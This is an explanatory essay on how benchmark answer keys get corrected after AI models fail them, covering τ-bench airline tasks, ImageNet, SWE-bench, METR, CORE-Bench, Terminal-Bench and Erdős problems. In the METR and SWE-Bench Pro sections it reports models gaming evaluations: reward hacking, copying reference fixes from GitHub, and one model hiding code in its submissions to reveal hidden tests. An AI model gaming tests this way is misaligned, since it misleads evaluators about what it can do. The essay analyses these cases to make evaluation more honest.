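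So a second group of readers, who had tested models other than Opus 4.5, thought the upgrade route was part of the policy. This is the best evidence that Opus 4.5's reading was natural. It isn't conclusive, because the auditors' rule is a paraphrase. The sentence that Opus 4.5 quoted permits a change of cabin but doesn't mention upgrading as a way to change flights.

Researchers at Princeton instead left the faulty tasks out of their main results. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a page on the university's leaderboard for AI agents, states that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults in grading or specification, so agents are scored on the remaining 26. The count may not be independent, since the page links to Amazon's audit, which also lists 24. Dropping a disputed task avoids having to decide what its authors meant, but here it removes almost half the test.

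Sierra released τ³-bench in March 2026. Sierra's announcement, *𝜏³-Bench*, credits Amazon's audit and several contributions from Anthropic, and says the changes "tighten evaluation criteria to better reflect real policy and system behavior". The front page of Sierra's code repository, *τ-Bench*, reports more than 75 fixes across the benchmark, including removing wrong expected actions and adding missing fallback behaviours.

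Neither text states whether an agent may now upgrade a basic economy ticket in order to change the flight. The word "tighten" might suggest that Sierra ruled this out, but Sierra's reliance on Amazon's audit, which treats the upgrade as correct in at least one task, suggests the opposite. Sierra may also have decided differently in different tasks, depending on what the customer had agreed to pay. Both texts do establish that Anthropic only proposed fixes and that Sierra, which owns the test, made the final decision about them.

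### The customer's case and the airline's

The customer's case starts with the policy's wording, which lets her change cabin and lets economy passengers change flights. She pays the fare difference like anyone else, and a customer who needs to travel after a death in the family avoids paying for a second ticket. An employee who knew about the upgrade and didn't mention it would be giving poor service. The airline might not mind either, since it collects the higher fare and the customer gets the flexibility that comes with it, though later than usual.

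But airlines sell basic economy cheaply because of its restrictions. American Airlines' *Basic Economy* page offers the lowest price in return for limits that include no changes after the first 24 hours, with some exceptions. Suppose basic economy costs $150 and economy $200. If anyone can upgrade later, a traveller who might need to change has no reason to pay $200 upfront. She can buy the cheap ticket and pay the other $50 only if her plans change, so the airline loses $50 on every such traveller whose plans don't change. The optional downgrade is even worse, because if the airline refunds the difference, the customer ends up with a changed basic economy ticket at no extra cost and the ban has no effect.

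An airline would also worry about consistency. If the model looks for loopholes when a customer's story is sad, two people with the same ticket get different treatment, and customers will soon learn which stories work. Sierra built the benchmark partly to measure whether agents apply rules reliably across many conversations.

The airline's and the customer's interests conflict less over cancellation. NerdWallet's *Basic Economy vs. Main Cabin* explains that the US Department of Transportation lets travellers cancel within 24 hours without penalty, so an agent who offers this is telling customers about a right they already have. After that, some real airlines still let customers cancel their cheapest tickets, but they decide how much to charge. United, for example, gives basic economy passengers who cancel a partial credit.

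On balance, cancelling and rebooking within 24 hours should pass, and upgrading, changing and then downgrading should fail, because it leaves the customer with exactly what the policy forbids. The specification doesn't settle whether an upgrade that the customer keeps and pays for should pass. Answer keys that treat refusal as correct are some evidence that Sierra meant to exclude it, but they may show only that the authors hadn't thought of it. Yao and colleagues deliberately wrote the simplest policies they could, loosely modelled on real ones, and there was no actual airline with revenue to protect. Sierra may never have held a view on the matter that a correction could restore. If so, either wording would be a new decision about what the test rewards.

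An airline using such an agent for real customers could decide whether to allow the workaround if it learned of the gap in its policy in time. A human employee who spotted the gap could ask a manager before using it. If the agent had asked first in the test, it would have left the booking alone, as the answer key required, and the airline would have decided whether to sell upgrades on those terms.

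## Benchmark answer keys corrected after models failed them

Anthropic's corrections to the airline tasks followed a common pattern. A strong model fails some items on a benchmark, and people look at those items and find that the answer key was wrong. Many such corrections are plainly right. But people who check only the items a model failed will find only the mistakes that lowered its score. They will miss bad answers that were marked right, so the corrected score can be further from the truth than the original.

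### Relabelling ImageNet

ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into a thousand classes, was the main test of image recognition for most of the 2010s. Its validation set, which researchers use for scoring, has 50,000 images with one label each. The builders searched the web for pictures of a class, such as "quill", and asked people whether each picture showed one. Someone asked only about quills may well say yes to a feather boa. Many pictures also show several things, and a few pairs of classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", mean the same thing.

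In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues used image-recognition models to find better labels. From 19 models, they selected six whose combined suggestions covered 97% of the labels that experts had accepted on a trial set of 256 images. Where all the models agreed with the old label, the researchers kept it without checking it. For each of the remaining 24,889 images, five crowdsourced raters said which of up to eight candidate labels applied.

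When a model answers "feather boa" for a picture labelled "quill", its answer can both reveal a bad label and suggest a replacement. Checking a label because a model disagrees with it is fairly harmless, since an unnecessary check wastes only a rater's time. Using the model's answer as a candidate label is riskier, because raters can accept only what the old key or some model has proposed. Beyer and colleagues reduced this risk by showing raters a mixed list of candidates, so that they were not simply approving one model's answer.

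It is retroactive ratification to accept "feather boa" as a correct label after a model has given that answer, though none of the ImageNet researchers use the term. It is also a correction, because the label was always supposed to name something in the picture, and anyone can check whether it does by looking.

Every model's score rose under the new labels, but older models tended to gain more. VGG-16, a design from 2014, went from 71.6% to 79.0%, while Noisy Student, one of the best models of 2020, went from 88.4% to 90.6%. Beyer and colleagues concluded that part of the recent progress had come from learning the labellers' habits. For example, pictures of desktop computers usually show a monitor and a keyboard too, so a model that picked at random among the correct labels would match the official one about 30% of the time, but Noisy Student matched it 71% of the time.

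That finding also casts some doubt on the labels in the half of the validation set that nobody rechecked. Models that have learned the labellers' habits will probably repeat some of the labellers' mistakes, and where all six models repeated a mistake, the wrong label stayed.

*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reviewed only answers that the key marked wrong. It used 20,000 ImageNet images for which experts had already listed every acceptable label they knew of. A panel of five reviewed all 676 answers marked wrong for a large model called ViT-3B, and decided that 298 (44%) were correct, unclear or marked against a faulty label. The panel also reviewed 198 previously unassessed answers from a second model, Greedy Soups, and found that 92 were correct or had been marked against a faulty label.

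Some of these decisions took research. One model called a car a taxi, though only its yellow colour suggested one. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, then found photographs of taxis there with the same kind of car and licence plate. Research could not settle the case in the paper's title, a picture labelled "dough" that a model called a bagel. The contents of the photograph are clear, but it is unclear when the word "bagel" starts to apply. ImageNet's builders had not specified this, so accepting the model's answer added to their definition of the label.

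The review raised ViT-3B's score from 96.3% to 97.9%, while the best human labeller, who had done a subset of 1,000 images, rose only from 97.3% to 97.4%. This difference doesn't show that the panel favoured machines, since experts had already reviewed the human's answers in an earlier study. But the panel saw the model's answer and its confidence while deciding, and the mammography experiments show that a suggestion can sway even a specialist. Vasudevan and colleagues also acknowledge that they never reviewed images where the models had agreed with a wrong label. A 2026 paper on the continued relabelling is titled *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*.

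### SWE-bench and its borrowed tests

Reviewers can check an image label by looking at the image, but benchmark designers mostly rely on automated tests to check software. SWE-bench, released in 2023, took its tests from existing software projects. Each task is a problem that somebody reported to one of 12 open-source Python projects and that the project's developers have since fixed. An AI system gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code. It passes if its version satisfies two sets of tests, which it never sees. Tests in the first set failed before the developers' fix and passed afterwards. Tests in the second set passed both before and after the fix, and are used to check that the system's change hasn't broken anything else.

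The developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, often after a discussion that the AI system can't read. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had reported that the library ignored a setting called "copy". The developers decided to withdraw the setting and display a warning, and the test passes only if the warning matches theirs word for word. A system would fail if it made the setting work, even though that is a natural response to the complaint.

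OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them saw a serious fault. The screeners flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team then released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, OpenAI's model at the time, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. An easier mix of tasks may account for some of the increase, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

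OpenAI chose the tasks at random, so models' failures did not affect which tasks were screened. However, the screeners were asked to rate two faults that make good answers fail, descriptions that were too vague and tests that rejected valid solutions, while they could report tests that were too easy to pass only in a box for other comments.

### Suspicious successes

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) examined whether the models or the tests caused the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

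In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow, meaning they required details the description never mentioned. One task is to make pylint, a tool for checking Python code, show the types that programmers have declared in its diagrams. The tests begin by importing a function called `get_annotation`, which the developers wrote for their own fix. A system that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check any diagram.

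Another 26 tasks had tests that were too wide, covering work that the task descriptions didn't mention. One task, from the algebra library sympy, describes a single fault in which a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic misses the root zero. The developers had fixed three faults in that function at once, and the tests check all three. Models often fixed the described fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

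OpenAI could have stopped there, repaired or removed the 82 tasks, and reported higher scores, but it also looked into some successes. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One came from the web framework Django, and its tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included information about the parameter from Django's later history. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce details of some tasks, or of the developers' fixes, from memory.

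So the same faulty test could fail a system that solved the problem in its own way and pass one that had memorized the answer. Repairing the tests would not have removed the advantage of memorization. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. This was more cautious than rescoring, which could have raised its own models' scores.

The audit did not measure how often a wrong fix passes. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that the SWE-ABS project wrote stronger tests and applied them to the top 30 submissions on Verified. The new tests rejected about 20% of the fixes that the old ones had accepted, and all 30 submissions changed rank. Some of the new tests may also be too narrow. But if the 20% figure is roughly right, about 16 points of an 80% score come from fixes that don't work. The 82 tasks that OpenAI found faulty make up 16.4% of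 the benchmark, so the errors in the two directions could be about equally large.

### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation that developers move to SWE-Bench Pro, whose public part has 731 longer tasks. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, confirmed 200 as broken. Engineers working in parallel, five to a task, counted 249. OpenAI asked the engineers to form their own view before reading the automated analysis, a sensible guard against anchoring.

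This time the auditors also looked for tests that check too little and so let an incomplete fix pass. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-led review, the largest gap of any category. If the engineers were right, an audit left mostly to AI agents would have missed many of the faults that inflate scores.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

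In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired 391 of the benchmark's tasks and discarded 89. They work at Scale AI, which created the benchmark, and at Reflection AI. Many of the repairs were technical fixes to the grading software, but 119 addressed requirements that were in the tests and missing from the instructions. One of those tasks asks for a program that lists the applications on a Mac. Under the instructions, the program should use the folder's name if it can't read an application's name. Two of the systems the researchers ran followed this instruction and returned "Sample.app", but the correct answer in the hidden test was "Sample".

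Dan and colleagues added a line to the instructions saying that the ".app" ending must be removed, rather than changing the test to accept "Sample.app". They followed this policy throughout because they held that weakening a test to fit an instruction changes what the benchmark measures. To check the new wording, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution solved the task from the text alone, and the repair was kept only if that solution passed the test.

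This is close to the opposite of retroactive ratification. The output that exposed the fault still counts as a failure, and later systems get a clearer specification. The drawback is that an incidental choice by the original developers becomes an official requirement, but this matters little for comparing systems as long as they all take the new version. Dan and colleagues discarded a task when its test depended so closely on the reference solution that describing the requirement would have given the answer away.

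They also dealt with false passes. A leading model had copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub, which hosts the projects' code, on 351 of the tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 account for almost 16 percentage points on the 731-task benchmark. Dan and colleagues cite a similar result from a separate repair effort, SWE-Bench Pro Verified. Blocking such leaks there turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes, and an audit of failures alone would have missed all 186.

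### The arithmetic of auditing only failures

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 800 of them correctly. The answer key wrongly fails 5% of the correct answers, which is 40, and wrongly passes 5% of the 200 incorrect ones, which is 10. The reported score is 760 + 10 out of 1,000, or 77%. If auditors then check every failure and restore the 40 correct answers, the score rises to 81%. The true score is 80%, so the audit reduces the error from three points too low to one point too high.

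If the key instead marks 20% of the wrong answers as correct, that adds 40 answers. The reported score is then 760 + 40 out of 1,000, or 80%, which is exactly right because the two kinds of error cancel out. The same audit now raises the score to 84%, which is four points too high.

| | 5% false passes | 20% false passes |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers marked right | 760 | 760 |
| Wrong answers marked right | 10 | 40 |
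| Reported score | 77% | 80% |
| Score after auditing failures | 81% | 84% |
| True score | 80% | 80% |

More generally, let *p* be the share of answers that are truly right, *a* the share of right answers that the key fails, and *b* the share of wrong answers that it passes. Then:

- reported score = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*
- score after auditing failures = *p* + (1 − *p*)*b*

The audited score is always too high by the share of false passes, (1 − *p*)*b*. The reported score is off by the difference between that share and the share of false fails, *pa*. So auditing failures brings a score closer to the truth only if false fails outnumber false passes by more than two to one. In the example, the ratio is four to one with 5% false passes and one to one with 20%.

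Auditors have to check some passes to estimate this ratio, but a random sample is often enough. At a false-pass rate of 5%, a hundred passes would contain about one wrong answer. At 20%, they would contain about five, and removing 5% of the 800 original passes would bring the audited score back down from 84% to 80%. A sample of a hundred gives only a rough estimate, but it would alert the auditors to a problem.

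Auditing only failures distorts comparisons between models more than it distorts single scores. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, and the answer key marks 5% of right answers wrong and 5% of wrong answers right. Both models score 77%. If a developer audits only its own model's failures, that model gains a four-point lead without being any better. Auditing both models' failures removes this false lead, but still slightly favours weak models over strong ones, because weak models give more wrong answers that can be marked right.

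These calculations assume that the auditors never excuse a real mistake. In the example with 5% false passes, 190 of the failures are genuine. If the auditors wrongly accepted one in ten of them, perhaps because they could see the model's answer and it sounded plausible, the score would rise by another 1.9 points to 82.9%.

### Checking the passes

METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, routinely checks models' successes. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, with length judged by how long a human expert needs. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs a model six times on each task, then uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for signs of reward hacking. Several people review the suspicious runs and decide on any score changes.

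In November 2025 METR put the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, at 2 hours 42 minutes. METR had reviewed failed runs and found seven faulty tasks, and leaving them out raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. It kept the lower figure as its main result and called the exercise "a highly biased procedure" because it had investigated only failures. Leaving out the same tasks also raised the older GPT-5's time horizon by about 28%, so the comparison between the two models did not change. Counting reward hacks as successes would have given GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a time horizon of 3 hours 50 minutes.

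For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, counting reward hacks as successes would have multiplied the estimated time horizon more than twentyfold, compared with an increase of about 40% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR (2026) detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one case, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests. The time horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's standard method, and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Discarding the runs with cheating gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust, and says its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

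METR has good reason to count these runs as failures, because it defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task rules out. But this may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding the runs avoids that problem but leaves several of the longest tasks with no data. METR publishes all three figures, so readers can see how much the result depends on how these runs are treated.

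CORE-Bench got such a check only after its creators had declared it solved. The benchmark asks AI agents to rerun the code behind scientific papers and answer questions about the results, and its hardest version has 45 tasks. In late 2025 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, told the team that runs its leaderboard that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better when run in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. He also pointed out faults in the grading. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes the problems the team found. The team had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within the range those runs predicted. When the three results were identical, the range had no width, so even a tiny rounding difference made an answer fail. Some questions also had more than one valid reading.

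The team regraded eight of Opus 4.5's answers as correct and dropped a task whose data had disappeared from the web, raising the model's score from 78% to 95%. The corrections look sound, since a rounding difference doesn't affect whether an agent has reproduced a paper. But in its announcement, the team gave no regraded score for any other model and didn't mention checking for undeserved passes. It explained that such grading errors had been hard to notice when the best agents solved only about 20% of the tasks, because hardly any agent got far enough to be marked wrong unfairly.

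Strong agents also expose benchmark faults that work in their favor. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used language models to search the records of top agents' runs for sound work marked wrong and for answers marked right even though the run had not really reproduced the paper. They also looked for answers that an agent could simply read in a file supplied with the task. They found errors in 15 of the original tasks and shortcuts of this sort in 20.

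Opus 4.5 with Claude Code scored 89.7% on the corrected version, down from 95%. Ten of the corrected version's 39 tasks are new, so the drop doesn't measure how much the shortcuts had helped. It also isn't clear how often Opus 4.5 had taken a shortcut. People read the records of every failure but only of the passes that the language models had flagged, so even this audit didn't treat failures and passes quite equally.

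### Regrading everyone

Developers who correct an answer key because of one model should also apply the new key to the other models, as Anthropic did for GPT-5 on BrowseComp-Plus. Regrading stored transcripts takes little work, but if the task has changed as well as the grading, developers have to rerun every system on it.

Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on tasks done by typing commands into a computer, took this more demanding route. For version 2.1, Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 and published results for a range of agents on both versions. Most agents improved, and the largest gain was 12.1 points, for Claude Code with Opus 4.6. Buchanan, Linderman and Re's *Benchmarks as Software* compared 19 agents across the two versions and found a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean the same order. The old tasks had understated what most agents could do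 but had ranked them in about the right order.

Most of the faults had little to do with how any model worked. Nine tasks relied on outside resources that had changed since the release. In another, the instructions asked for PostgreSQL, but the tests expected a different database language. Eight tasks set resource limits that were too tight for at least one valid solution. Terminal-Bench accepted a leading model's solution, as well as the task author's own, as evidence that a limit was too tight, so an AI system's approach could determine how generous the limit should be. That is retroactive ratification, though probably harmless. Raising the limit restores what the author wanted if the original was a rough guess, but not if the task was meant to reward solutions that use few resources.

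Many of the fixes began as user reports. Z.AI, a Chinese company whose models compete on such tests, contributed to 11 of the 28. Its stake in the outcome matters less than Anthropic's did in the airline tasks, because Terminal-Bench published a discussion of each change and tested many companies' models on the revised benchmark.

After the repairs, no task remains unsolved in Terminal-Bench 2.1 or SWE-Bench Pro V2, and the best system now solves 99.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2. Dan and colleagues correctly take this as confirmation that every task is solvable. But it also reflects that auditors tend to suspect tasks that every model fails, and they may overlook a task that every model passes because its tests are weak.

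One way to avoid this is to keep the auditors from knowing which tasks models fail. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports an audit by two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, of 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection used to train coding agents. When the auditors judged whether a test was too strict, they could see its code and the reference solution but not how often models passed the task. To show that a test was too strict, they had to write an alternative fix and run the test to confirm that it rejected the fix. To show that a test was too weak, they needed a counterexample that exposed a faulty fix.

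The rules for repairs were also strict, and only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed the checks. But deciding whether an alternative fix is a reasonable reading of the task still takes judgment, and in this audit that judgment came from the same family of AI models that had written the fix.

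## Erdős problems answered in a sense nobody intended

The benchmark designers discussed so far mostly changed their answer keys so that a model's unexpected answer would pass. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, did the opposite. In November 2025 an AI system solved a problem exactly as he had worded it on his website, and Bloom proposed rewording it so that it stayed open.

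### What "open" means on Bloom's site

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems in papers and letters. Bloom began collecting them in 2023 on a site called Erdős Problems, which listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones by August 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Erdős stated some problems ambiguously, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version. A listed problem can differ from what Erdős intended because he didn't write what he meant or because Bloom left something out when he copied it.

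The label "open" doesn't mean much either. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, quote a rough definition under which a problem is open if at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found existing solutions to ten Erdős problems listed as open. Others have no known solution because nobody has tried to solve them. The mathematician Terence Tao, who keeps a public list of AI results on these problems, warns that many of the easier ones have never been seriously studied, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*.

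### Problem 124

Problem 124 concerns a few different whole numbers, called bases, that are each at least 3. The fractions 1/(*d* − 1), one for each base *d*, must add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 just qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of the bases, counting 1 as a power and using each power of each base at most once. With 3, 4 and 7, for example, 100 is 27 (a power of 3) plus 16 (a power of 4) plus 49, 7 and 1 (powers of 7).

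Boris Alexeev, a mathematician, gave the problem to Aristotle, a system from the startup Harmonic. It proved that the answer is yes and wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The result follows from a known fact called Brown's criterion:

1. Put all the powers in order of size. For 3, 4 and 7 the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16.
2. Brown's criterion states that if no number in such a list is more than one greater than the sum of those before it, the list can make every whole number, because no gap ever opens.
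3. Let *x* be the next number in the list. The powers of a base *d* that come before it add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1), by the usual formula for adding successive powers.
4. Adding this up over all the bases gives at least *x* − 1, because the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1. So *x* is never more than one greater than the sum before it.

The argument needs the 1s at the start of the list. In a 1996 paper, Stefan Burr, Erdős, Ronald Graham and Winnie Li asked a harder question that excluded the smallest powers of every base, including the 1s. They also required that the bases have no common factor, since if every base were even, every sum would be even too. Erdős repeated the question in two collections published in 1997 but left out both requirements. The wording on Bloom's site matched this easier version.

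Alexeev wrote on the site's discussion thread that Aristotle had solved "a" version of the problem but not "the" version. Bloom planned to keep the problem open, add the missing condition to the main statement, and note in the remarks that the easier version had been solved. Alexeev called this reasonable and suggested, as an alternative, listing the two versions as separate, linked problems. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page in the company's library of Lean statements, took that approach. As of May 2026, it credited Alexeev and Aristotle with the easier version and listed no solver for the harder one.

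### Whether the rewording was fair

This can look like changing the standard after the fact. The site's question was precise, nobody had published an answer, and Aristotle found one. Problems also tend to look easier once someone has solved them. If Bloom could always reply that Erdős had meant something else, nobody could ever be sure that an AI system had solved a problem on the site.

Bloom had better evidence than his own recollection, though, because the harder question had been in print for 29 years, with Erdős as one of its authors. Bloom also kept the easier result on record, and Alexeev, who stood to lose some credit, agreed with him. The change corrected the specification without ratifying the output that had prompted it, because the new wording was closer to an earlier intent and excluded that output.

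What Erdős meant in 1997 is less certain. In a discussion among Lean users, Bloom suggested that Erdős might have known the easy solution and miswritten the harder problem he had in mind, but called this pure speculation (Zulip Chat Archive, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, 2025). He also gave a reason to doubt it, which was that the 1996 paper would probably have mentioned the easy solution if its writers had known it. Erdős had died before the collections came out, so nobody could ask him.

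But Bloom could justify keeping the harder question open without settling whether the easier version was a slip or a second problem. Erdős and his co-authors had clearly asked the harder question, and Aristotle had not answered it. Alexeev's suggestion of two linked problems was slightly better, since it would have given full credit for the easier one without requiring anyone to guess what Erdős intended.

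### Seven hundred problems and thirteen useful answers

Feng and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind or universities, found the same difficulty on a larger scale. They spent a week in December 2025 running Aletheia, a mathematics system built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 problems then listed as open. Aletheia checked its own answers and put forward 212 as possibly correct. Mathematicians, mostly from outside the relevant fields, made a quick first selection, and specialists then examined 27 candidates closely.

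The researchers could give a definite verdict on 200 of the 212 answers. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had intended. The other 50 were valid proofs of something else, often something trivial. If the researchers had counted all 63 as successes, they could have reported almost five times as many.

Most of the misreadings happened because the researchers had not given Aletheia the explanations on Bloom's site of how it uses technical terms. Some terms, such as "convolution", have more than one standard meaning, and Aletheia often chose the wrong one. The intended meanings were already in writing in these cases, so calling the answers unintended did not require guessing what Erdős meant. The 50 misses are therefore partly the researchers' fault, and a better prompt might have avoided many of them.

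Other misreadings came from mistakes by Erdős or by the site. For Problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a nontrivial question, which the site had copied accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős. Outside experts then told the researchers that the formulation in that paper was flawed. Erdős's exact words would normally be excellent evidence of what he intended, but in this case they misstated the problem.

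Eight of the 13 useful answers were to problems that already had solutions in the literature, and three of the other five solved only part of a problem. Before a final round of checks, the researchers had believed that nine were new. Quanta Magazine later reported four new and nine old, perhaps because someone had found an earlier solution to one more. Feng and colleagues were judging their own system, so their strictness counts in their favour. They also planned to propose better wording for the problems that Aletheia had answered in an unintended sense.

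### A trivial solution, step by step

Problem 728 is whether there are infinitely many triples of numbers *a*, *b* and *n* such that *a*!*b*! divides *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)!, where *n*! means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*. In the original wording, *a* and *b* also each had to be at least some small fixed fraction of *n*, and *a* + *b* had to exceed *n* by more than a constant times log *n*, which is only about 14 when *n* is a million.

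One solution needs almost no mathematics:

1. Let *b* equal *n*.
2. Then *a* + *b* − *n* is just *a*, so *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)! is *n*!*a*!.
3. The other product, *a*!*b*!, is also *a*!*n*!. The two are equal, so one divides the other.
4. Let *a* be half of *n*. Then *a* + *b* exceeds *n* by half of *n*, which is more than any constant times log *n* once *n* is large enough.

So *n* = 1,000, *b* = 1,000 and *a* = 500 works, as do infinitely many larger triples, but nobody learns anything about factorials from them. The site's users repaired the problem by adding an upper limit, requiring *a* + *b* − *n* to lie between two fixed multiples of log *n*. That rules out *b* = *n* for large *n*, because *a* would have to be both a fixed fraction of *n* and only a few times log *n*.

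In January 2026 two amateurs, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to solve the repaired version, and Barreto had Aristotle check the proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) gives the argument in ordinary mathematical language. Tao wrote that the AI had solved it "in the spirit of the problem", and added that the site's community had reconstructed that spirit. A reconstruction is weaker evidence of what Erdős wanted than the 1996 paper on Problem 124, because other people have to infer his intent. But it's hard to believe he wanted *b* = *n*, and Tao calls such trivial solutions "unwanted".

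### What a machine-checked proof settles

Lean checks that each step of a proof follows from the previous ones. If it accepts a proof, the theorem is true as stated. It would accept both the solution with *b* = *n* and the much harder proof of the repaired problem, because each proves its own statement.

Lean can't check whether a Lean statement matches the written problem, or whether the written problem matches what Erdős intended, so people have to decide both. Less than an hour after a Lean user posted the news about Problem 124, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone familiar with Erdős's problems to confirm that the Lean statement was right. Bloom confirmed that it matched a problem Erdős had asked in at least one source. The difficulty was in deciding whether the problem as written matched what Erdős intended.

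The answer to part of Problem 741 depends on what "density" means. The density of a set is the share of all whole numbers that belong to it in the long run. For some sets this share doesn't approach a single value, so mathematicians also use an upper and a lower density, the highest and lowest levels to which the share keeps returning. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes an AI agent that disproved the conjecture for exact density and proved it for upper density. The lower-density version remained open, but Bloom's site marked the problem as solved. This was more generous than the decision on Problem 124, which stayed open because one version was still unsolved.

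### Navier–Stokes with and without a force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million Millennium Prize for settling whether a smoothly flowing fluid can "blow up", meaning that some part of it reaches infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had proved that such a fluid can blow up if a smooth outside force acts on it (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*).

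Being allowed to choose the force makes the problem easier, because one can design a flow first and then work out what force would produce it. But the force usually becomes badly behaved as the fluid blows up, and the prize problem requires a smooth force. In 2023 Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose methods OpenAI's proof relied on, achieved a blow-up with a force that was not smooth in the related Euler equations, which leave out friction.

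Charles Fefferman, the Princeton mathematician who wrote the official statement of the prize problem, listed four results that would settle it. Two are proofs that a fluid with no outside force never blows up, and two are examples of breakdown in which a smooth force is allowed. OpenAI said its proof met two of the official conditions, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved".

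Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that many mathematicians nevertheless regard the problem without a force as the real one. A likely reason is that a force could be what causes the blow-up. Fefferman makes this point about a related simplification, in which the fluid has walls around it, and says that "without a boundary it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". OpenAI's proof left open whether a fluid can blow up with no outside force. On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a 79-page paper, written with extensive help from AI, arguing that it can. Faisal reported the next day that they had not yet released a numerical calculation on which the proof depends. Terence Tao wrote that month that the proof has a version a computer can check.

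Accepting OpenAI's proof as a solution to the prize problem is not retroactive ratification, because the official statement already allowed a force. Unlike in Problem 124, where the earlier document supported the harder version, the original wording here supports the easier one. Anyone who now insisted that only an unforced blow-up could win the prize would be changing the terms after the fact, though they could reasonably consider an unforced blow-up the more important result. The Clay Institute makes the final decision, and its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance among mathematicians before it will consider an award. OpenAI has said it does not intend to seek the prize.

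### Fixing the statement first

Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the meaning of each problem in FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, before testing any model. Bloom selected problems from the 652 that were open in August 2026, and these became 68 conjectures in Lean. When a problem contained several possible questions, he chose the one that best captured its "spirit", usually the hardest. Fifty of the Lean statements came from Google DeepMind's library. Software wrote the other 18, which Bloom checked against the original problems.

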